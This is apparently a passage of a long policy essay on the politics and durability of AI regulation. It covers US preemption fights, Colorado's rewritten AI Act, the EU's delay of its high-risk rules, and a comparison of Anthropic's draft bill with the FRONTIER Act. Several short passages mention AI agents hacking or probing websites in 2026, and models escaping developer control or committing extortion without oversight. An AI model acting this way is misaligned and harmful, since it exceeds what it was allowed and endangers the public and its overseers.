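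| Delay of the EU's rules for high-risk AI (2025–2026) | European companies, then the European Commission | Civil society groups, trade unions | EU bodies agreed to the delay |

### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. When Congress preempts state laws, it usually replaces them with federal rules, as it did for food labels in 1990, but this clause included none. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* cites an estimate by the advocacy group Public Citizen that the clause would probably have blocked more than 200 state laws.

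When the White House invited advice on AI policy early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked it to override state laws, and OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework. TechNet, a trade association whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed.

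Lobbyists for large technology companies pressed for the clause once it reached the Senate, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the clause as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the companies mostly let trade associations make the case in public. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted the ban but were afraid of looking greedy.

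Anthropic, though still a member of TechNet, departed from the industry position and opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" because it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

Most of the opposition came from people with no stake in the AI industry. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, four Republican votes would be enough to pass the change. By late June, at least four Republicans had expressed doubts about the clause.

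Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the effort in the Senate, had tied the ban to federal money. Senate rules required the clause to affect the budget, so he offered $500 million in new broadband funding to states that complied. A state that took the money and later enforced its AI laws would also have risked its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. Montana's share was worth 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent, so the offer was most tempting to the states least likely to regulate AI.

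The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Cruz offered to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists, but critics pointed out that even these laws would have been vulnerable if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn accepted the deal, then abandoned it and joined a Democrat in proposing to remove the whole clause. On July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

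That margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban on state AI laws once the deal had collapsed, and the head of the children's charity Common Sense Media said that hours earlier it had looked as if the ban might pass. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the ban might well have survived.

Nashville's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, and its role fits the argument about incumbents better than anything the AI companies did. Musicians and record companies own assets that would lose value if anyone could copy a famous voice, so they had good reason to defend the law. However, they were not AI companies, and the law did not concern catastrophic risks.

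Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when David Sacks led a push to add it to the annual defence bill. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm among the companies that had argued for a federal standard to override state laws. Lawmakers on the defence committees resisted. More than 290 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress to oppose the measure, according to the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. On December 2 the House majority leader conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

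### The executive order

Nine days later Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. The attorney general had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose part of their broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

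Much of this depended on the list, which was due in March 2026. The department had not published it by about May, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Without the list, no state was officially subject to losing broadband money, and the countdown to the communications regulator's deadline had not started.

The threat alone had some effect. In April some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill because they feared it would cost the state $900 million, as Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported. Nationally, more than $22 billion was at stake, just over half the programme's funding.

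Other states kept legislating. States had enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count cited by S&P Global, and legislators introduced even more bills in 2026. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that Illinois's audit bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". By then, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from anyone.

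In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court had ruled on the question by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How Colorado's law fell

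Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law the executive order criticised directly. The act required companies to assess in advance whether AI they used in decisions such as hiring and lending might discriminate. On April 9, 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Later that month, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional right to equal protection. This was the administration's first court action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

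Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines while legislators rewrote the act, and on April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Klamann explains in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination* that companies must now tell applicants when AI will help judge them. Rejected applicants can ask for a human to reconsider. The new law drops the duty to assess the risk of discrimination in advance.

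Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the act almost from the start, so the lawsuit probably sped up changes that were already under way. Polis publicly expressed misgivings when he signed the act. Within weeks he, the attorney general and the senator who had introduced the bill announced that they wanted to revise it, according to xAI's complaint, which Law360 reproduces. The legislature postponed the act in August 2025, according to LexBlog, well before the executive order. Polis had also supported the ten-year federal moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

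A task force of technology companies, business groups, unions and progressive organisations negotiated the replacement, which the bill's sponsor described as something "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with". Klamann thought the compromise had made the lawsuit moot, but LawFuel reports that the case remains active and that the pause covers the new law too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it.

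No large AI developer stood out as a defender of the original act. This isn't surprising, because the act, like Texas's HB 1709, put much of its paperwork on developers' customers.

### The three-year freeze

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in place of state ones. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay licensed evaluators to audit them twice a year. The draft would have barred states from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office wrote in an explanatory document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption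 of state laws* (2026).

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the sections on frameworks and audits would also have expired after three years. The draft would therefore have suspended state laws that have no end date in favour of federal duties that would lapse unless Congress renewed them. Opponents of these duties would only have needed to block the renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law.

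The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected its preemption of state laws. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

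Obernolte and Trahan conceded part of this. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override a narrower set of state rules, and on November 19 Trahan's office proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Safety groups probably deserve much of the credit for the first change. The second came two weeks after Trahan's party won control of the House, so voters may deserve more of the credit for it.

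### Europe's delay

The effort to delay parts of the European Union's AI Act succeeded. The act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed its own delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, most high-risk systems would have until December 2027 at the latest to comply, and AI built into products such as medical devices would have until August 2028. EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

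More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions had campaigned against the package. But the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply were badly behind schedule, so even people who supported the duties could see a case for postponing them. The campaigners also lacked the kind of allies who had mattered in America, where state officials fought the moratorium because it would have taken away their powers. Europe's national governments had no such reason to resist, and many wanted the delay.

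The largest American developers had less at stake in the Commission's proposal than European manufacturers did. It made few changes to the act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

A delay in one place can encourage another. Goodwin lists the European agreement among the developments behind Colorado's decision to set up its task force. The agreement came too late to influence that decision, since the task force began work in late 2025, but the Commission had already published its proposal.

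### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next AI laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. It started with more than $100 million and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate groups for state elections.

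On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, is one of its leaders. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. This is the clearest case of a large developer paying to defend AI restrictions in general. By then, however, Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much.

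OpenAI endorsed state and federal audits in 2026 while its president, Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against state regulation. Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI did not formally contradict itself, but a legislator weighing its endorsement against Leading the Future's advertisements would probably have worried more about the advertisements.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Anthropic's money therefore can't explain much of the result. A group's success rate is a poor guide to its influence anyway, since groups like to support candidates who are already likely to win.

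The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, is very unlikely to pass a plain moratorium on state AI laws before 2029, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. They can't easily pass a strict federal law either, since Trump could veto it and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Until 2029, Congress will probably replace state AI laws only with a law both parties can accept.

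That still leaves the courts and the administration's control over grants. Democrats are not united on the subject either. Three of the six representatives who released the draft Great American AI Act were Democrats.

### Which conditions AI laws meet

The record of other industries suggested four conditions for a rule to last: stable beneficiaries, assets that would lose value if the rule were repealed, no way to avoid the rule, and a convincing public reason for it. AI laws meet the first two poorly if AI companies are supposed to be the beneficiaries.

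The companies have taken different sides at different times. Microsoft proposed licences for frontier developers in 2023, but its lobbyists were pushing for the moratorium two years later. OpenAI wanted a voluntary national framework in early 2025 but accepted mandatory audits in 2026. Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, and his company sued Colorado in 2026. Those positions could be consistent, since the California bill addressed catastrophes and the Colorado rules addressed discrimination.

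These companies changed position while remaining near the top of the industry. So far, divisions among the incumbents have mattered more than their displacement. Rapid turnover among the leaders could make steady support even harder to maintain, but 18 months is too short to tell.

Few companies had made large investments that depended on the laws, either. Colorado and the EU weakened or postponed duties that had not yet begun to apply, and New York softened its RAISE Act before it took effect. SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which had also begun to apply, have survived. Coate and Morris's theory predicts this pattern, because companies that have already adapted to a rule have more reason to support keeping it.

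A simpler explanation, however, is that the surviving duties were the cheaper ones and mostly required what frontier developers were already doing. A better test would be a costly AI law that came under attack several years after companies had reorganised to comply with it.

One of the best arguments that opponents of American AI rules have is that the rules don't bind foreign developers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the moratorium as a way to stay ahead of adversaries, and a lobbying group that Meta funds ran advertisements warning about China. The argument would be much weaker if American rules also bound Chinese companies.

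Public support has been the greatest strength of state AI laws. *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (Matsui, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. But this support is for AI rules in general, and the arguments that moved senators in 2025 were about children and musicians. The laws on frontier models benefited because the moratorium threatened all state AI laws at once.

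Supporters of preemption seem to have learned from this. The executive order ruled out asking Congress to override state laws on child safety. The Great American AI Act draft went further and spared laws on how people use AI, so it would have overridden frontier safety laws without touching the most popular state laws. Even so, the draft met enough resistance that its sponsors retreated. This suggests that frontier laws have some defenders of their own, though the draft was not a very demanding test of that support, because safety groups, unions and parts of the industry all opposed it.

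State governments fit the conditions better than any AI company does. They gain from state AI laws whichever developer is ahead, and a federal ban on those laws would take away their existing power to legislate. Seventeen Republican governors defended that power against their own party's leaders. States don't always defend it, as Polis showed in Colorado, and a large enough threat to a state's grants may change a legislature's mind.

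### Whether the companies' support made a difference

Companies may endorse laws that would have lasted anyway. Suppose that popular AI laws survive 90 percent of the time and unpopular ones 50 percent of the time, whatever companies do. If companies endorse all the popular laws and none of the unpopular ones, endorsement will seem to raise a law's chance of survival by 40 percentage points even though it has no effect.

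A similar selection effect is plausible for AI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only shortly before it became law, and a company that wants good relations with a state has reason to praise a law it can't stop.

The most informative cases are those where large developers disagreed with a law's other supporters. Most large developers favoured the moratorium, while state officials, parents and advocacy groups opposed it, and the developers lost. This shows that state AI laws can survive without most incumbents' support. Amodei's article and Anthropic's later gift helped defend such laws, but the Senate vote would very likely have gone the same way without the article.

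No case yet shows incumbents rescuing an AI law that voters and state officials had stopped caring about. Colorado's is the closest example of a law that neither group defended. The governor had doubts about it, no large developer came to its defense, and it lost its most demanding requirement before it took effect.

Incumbents' support may matter more in disputes that get less public attention. A ten-year ban on every state AI law was simple enough for governors and parents to understand and oppose. Far fewer people would notice an amendment to the definition of a safety incident or to the revenue threshold for an audit. Developers' lobbyists would take part in that debate, and legislators might hear from few other people who understood the amendment's effects.

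## How a rule can survive and still restrain little

Large developers might keep an AI law in force for decades and still behave much as they would have without it. Whether a rule lasts and whether it restrains anyone are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | The rule changes what companies do | The rule changes little |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in force | Companies stopped making CFCs under the Montreal Protocol | A law requires a safety framework from a company that already publishes one |
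| It ends | The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares until Congress deregulated them | A temporary reporting duty expires before any company has had to change its practices |

A rule can fail while staying in force if it barely changes what the regulated companies do. People who expect AI restrictions to erode worry instead that effective rules will disappear. The failure of a hollow rule is harder to notice, because nobody campaigns against the rule and the government can cite it as proof that it has acted.

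### What a company would do after repeal

How much a rule restrains a company depends on what the company would do differently if the legislature repealed it. For example, a law might require safety tests that cost a developer $50 million a year. If the developer would spend $45 million on tests anyway, because its customers and staff expect them, the law adds only $5 million of testing. If it would otherwise spend $10 million, the law adds $40 million.

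These figures also suggest why rules that restrain little tend to last. A developer that would save $5 million a year from repeal is unlikely to lobby for it, while one that would save $40 million might. The more a rule restrains a company, the more reason the company has to oppose it, unless the rule also brings some benefit, such as a rival's customers. An incumbent's acceptance of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule works.

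California's SB 53 adds little restraint on the companies that were best prepared for it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it acknowledged that it and other leading developers already followed the practices the bill required. If California repealed the law, these companies would probably go on publishing safety frameworks and model reports for some time. The law does add a duty to report incidents to the state and penalties for companies that break their own frameworks, but it lets each company decide what its framework promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training models it couldn't be sure were safe, and nothing in the law prevented this.

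*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislatures have therefore mostly passed the bills least likely to change what companies do.

The test can mislead, however. Once DuPont had built factories for CFC substitutes, it would have had little reason to go back to CFCs, even if governments had ended the phase-out. A rule that has already transformed an industry may therefore seem to restrain little, so it also helps to ask what companies would have done if the rule had never existed.

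A rule that adds little today may add a lot later. If competition led the developer in the example to cut its testing budget from $45 million to $20 million, the law's $50 million minimum would add $30 million of testing. But this works only if the law itself sets the minimum. If the law only requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can lower the standard when it cuts its budget.

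### Procedures in place of results

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and created grievance procedures. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they showed that an employer took the law seriously, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Some did change hiring or promotion, but an outsider couldn't easily tell which.

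Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance. In the 2011 article *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues examined a sample of federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had increasingly accepted the structures without asking whether they worked, especially when a case depended on something nobody could observe directly. In effect, employers had helped to determine what the law required of them.

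AI safety is also hard to observe. A judge can easily check whether a developer has a framework, a safety team and a signed audit, but would find it much harder to check whether the developer's model would help someone build a weapon. Over time, the law could come to require only the paperwork.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in their 2025 paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety work can also serve a company's legal interests. Some privacy techniques, such as training a model on artificial data instead of personal records, can help a company argue that a law doesn't apply to what it is doing. Evaluations and methods for training models to behave well can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This can happen even when a safety test is good and the company is sincere. The paper does not measure how often regulators have relaxed a rule because of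 these techniques.

Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than about rules that are too strict. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

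- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider (15 of the 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13);
- influence over academic research (10);
- control over what information policymakers receive (9);
- the industry's prestige (7);
- influence over the media (7).

These figures show what a small group of experts believed; they don't measure how much influence companies had. But the experts' main concern is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and very different from the open-source developers' complaint that incumbents want rules too hard for their rivals to follow.

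The philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned in the 2025 article *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety regulation is at risk of capture. That risk is a reason to draft a law carefully, but it would be a reason to have no law only if the captured rule did more harm than good, for example by preventing legislators from passing a stronger one.

### Two bills for stopping a dangerous model

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It resembles the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July. Both would require outside evaluators, let the federal government stop a dangerous model and override some state laws. But they differ in ways that could decide whether a developer ever has to do something it doesn't want to do:

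| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate the largest developers | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the department asks |
| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgment is enough for a temporary order | A foreseeable, imminent risk, with a shorter list of causes |
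| What the courts do | Overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful | Decide every question afresh |
| Who can update the standards | A Commerce Department official, who must review the requirements for safety frameworks every year | Congress |
| Which state laws it overrides | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for catastrophic risks | Much the same laws, and also state orders suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk |

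Under either bill, a developer would choose its own evaluator. The draft lets the developer pay the evaluator if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator still wants to be rehired. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. A harsh report that makes losing the contract 50 percentage points more likely would cost it $10 million on average, even though this year's fee stays the same.

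The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this pressure by licensing evaluators. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part of the plan adequate. An evaluator could later lose its licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. It could also lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get the conclusions softened.

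Anthropic's draft has no licensing standards for auditors. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Transformer). Licensed evaluators would also compete for customers, but they could not go below the standards for a licence.

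### How each bill would block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order as soon as a preliminary review found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to let the developer respond and fix the problem first, but could skip this in an emergency. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

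An order would normally cover modified versions of the blocked model, so a company couldn't get round it by making small changes. It would also cover later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. According to Hashim, the department would have to present a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

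This difference matters because the government would often be uncertain. If officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model was about to help someone release a dangerous virus, they might reasonably want to suspend it while they learned more. The commerce secretary could try to justify a provisional order on that basis. A judge who had to decide every question afresh, and was instructed to weigh only the downsides of acting, would be more likely to refuse.

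But the thresholds in both bills are high. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, AI agents hacked or probed several websites and platforms in the summer of 2026, but none of the incidents reported so far appear to have caused widespread deaths or damage on that scale. To block one of those models, the government would have had to argue that the model was about to cause far more harm than it already had.

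Anthropic took the threshold from SB 53, a California law that uses the figures to define which risks a company's framework has to cover. A high threshold there only limits the paperwork, but in a law on blocking models it can prevent the government from acting. Politico's account of the draft also mentions only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes, such as extortion, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

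### Standards that only Congress could change

The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, according to Hashim. If today's tests became useless, evaluators could keep using them without breaking the law. States could not fill the gap, because the draft would override their laws on outside evaluation. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a federal law overriding many state safety laws should at least be able to change over time.

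A federal law is weaker if its standards are fixed or if it overrides state laws, and weaker still if it does both. States can demand more than a fixed federal standard if the law leaves them free to act, and a regulator can do so after state laws are overridden if it has the power to raise the federal standard. If the law fixes its standards and also overrides state laws, only Congress can strengthen them, and opponents only have to block a bill.

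Anthropic's federal draft is also hard to reconcile with its other positions. According to Quartz (2026), the company had said in June 2026 that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. It had also backed the Massachusetts evaluation bill, which the draft would have overridden, judging by Politico's summary.

Some of the draft's provisions are stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. Hashim, although very critical of the draft overall, praised its requirements for protecting a company's systems from intruders. The draft also addresses models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. A company that wanted an entirely empty law would have had little reason to add these provisions.

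### Weaknesses in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act could also restrain little, despite its stricter design. Its evaluators would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $300 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass. It would pass even if a $1 million repair could remove most of the risk, unless the Under Secretary's regulations required more. The developer also knows more about the benefits than anyone else and would have a strong incentive to estimate them generously.

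The evaluator could recommend corrections, and the developer would have to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. But the bill doesn't plainly require the developer to carry them out. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, a developer might be able to publish an unfavourable report and change very little, unless the risk was imminent enough for an emergency order.

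A licensed evaluator would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from its wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work without this protection, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator. But a careless evaluator would have little to fear except losing its licence.

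A future administration might also be able to make the law ineffective without repealing it. The largest developers' duty to hire an evaluator would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed one. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting the first licence. It does not delay its override of state laws, so California, New York and Illinois could lose their frontier AI rules well before the federal evaluations began.

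Funding is another weak point, because the fees the bill would collect from large developers are meant to cover only the cost of registering them. Unless Congress provided enough money for licensing and for reading the evaluators' reports, the office could fall behind on that work while the law remained in effect.

The bill has one useful safeguard against a federal government that loses interest in enforcing it. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue developers for federal penalties. But a state would have to pause its lawsuit if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, so a federal government friendly to the industry might take over the case and settle it for a small penalty.

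### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic at first defended the draft without reservations. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented proposals the company had been making since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company's tone soon changed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the draft translated the company's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted.

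His largest concession was on state laws. He wrote that any override should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. But he noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that left both the states and the federal government free to regulate. On this view, Congress would have to override some state laws to pass a federal one. That could be worthwhile if the federal law were strong, but Mowshowitz did not think the draft was.

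Cimino said that the power to block models was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government could never use it. He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He added that the developer would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

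Mowshowitz is right that waiting for proof is riskier when the damage could be permanent. But a mistaken suspension could also be expensive. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose nearly $5 billion if it had to switch off all its models for 45 days, which is almost five times the damage that counts as catastrophic in either bill. The loss to society would be smaller, since some customers could switch to a competitor, but suspension would still be a powerful threat to hold over a company.

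On December 7, Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said congressional offices had asked for the language and his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei personally wants, and the five principles he published in November may be a better guide. The draft still shows what the company's lobbyists were prepared to offer Congress, which could affect the law that eventually passes more than his own views do.

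### Whether the June order shaped the draft

Several critics attributed the draft to the government's treatment of Anthropic. Hashim called it the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The Commerce Department's June order about foreign users had led Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline for everyone. According to Politico, officials and executives settled the matter in "a whirlwind series of phone calls".

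The explanation is plausible, because a judge who owed the department no deference would be a good defence against a hasty order. But the critics inferred it from the text, and neither Cimino nor the company's spokesperson said the June order influenced the draft. Anthropic also had reasons to be wary of the government before the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not want an official to be able to shut down its main product overnight.

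It is unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic from another such order. Politico reported that the draft would bar any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. But Cimino wrote that it would not replace the government's export controls, which officials had used in June.

The FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic's critics prefer, contains a similar protection. Its emergency procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any action that bypassed it. So Anthropic is not alone in wanting to limit arbitrary government action, and such limits don't require a court to approve every order in advance.

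### The case for limited powers and weak beginnings

Broad official powers can make a rule less fair without making anyone safer. An administration could threaten to suspend the models of a company that had criticised it, and the threat might work without the public hearing of it. The FRONTIER Act would make an actual order hard to hide, since the secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish any final order. The secretary also could not keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts. But the courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so an abusive order might last for weeks. People who expect governments to misuse such powers can reasonably prefer a procedure that is harder to use.

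Incumbents may also want strict enforcement against their competitors. If a developer has paid for thorough testing, it loses money when a rival skips the tests, and its engineers are better placed than most regulators to notice. Altria's complaints about illegal e-cigarettes show that an incumbent can press a regulator to act. But this requires a rule that a competitor can clearly break. A company that has promised only to follow its own vague framework will rarely breach it. Frontier developers also have similar practices, so each might hesitate to demand an investigation that could later extend to its own models.

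A weak rule may lead to a stronger one. The ozone treaty became stricter over time, and so have state laws on frontier AI, moving from disclosure in California to audits in Illinois and perhaps independent tests in Massachusetts. Even a modest law can give a regulator trained staff, a record of incidents and experienced evaluators, which would make a stricter law easier to write and enforce.

A weak law can lead to a stronger one only if somebody keeps the power to strengthen it. The argument for starting with a weak law is therefore a good one for SB 53, which left other states free to go further and requires California to consider changes every year. It is much weaker for Anthropic's draft as Politico published it, because the draft would have stopped the states from experimenting and given no federal official the power to raise the standards. Hashim feared that the draft would use up a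 rare moment when Congress was willing to act.

### Features that would help a rule last and still bind

Some changes to these bills would make them harder to hollow out, though most of them have a cost:

- The government could assign each developer an evaluator and pay it from a fee on developers, which would remove the evaluator's fear of losing a client. The government would then need officials who could tell good evaluators from bad ones.
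- A regulator could set minimum standards and raise them as tests improved. To limit abuse, the law could require the regulator to publish its evidence and give companies time to adapt.
- The government could suspend a model at once, but a judge would have to confirm the order within a week or so. The judge would weigh the harm of leaving the model available as well as the harm of blocking it.
- Federal law could override a state's rules only while an equivalent federal duty was actually in force. If the Commerce Department never licensed an evaluator, for example, the state audit laws would continue to apply.
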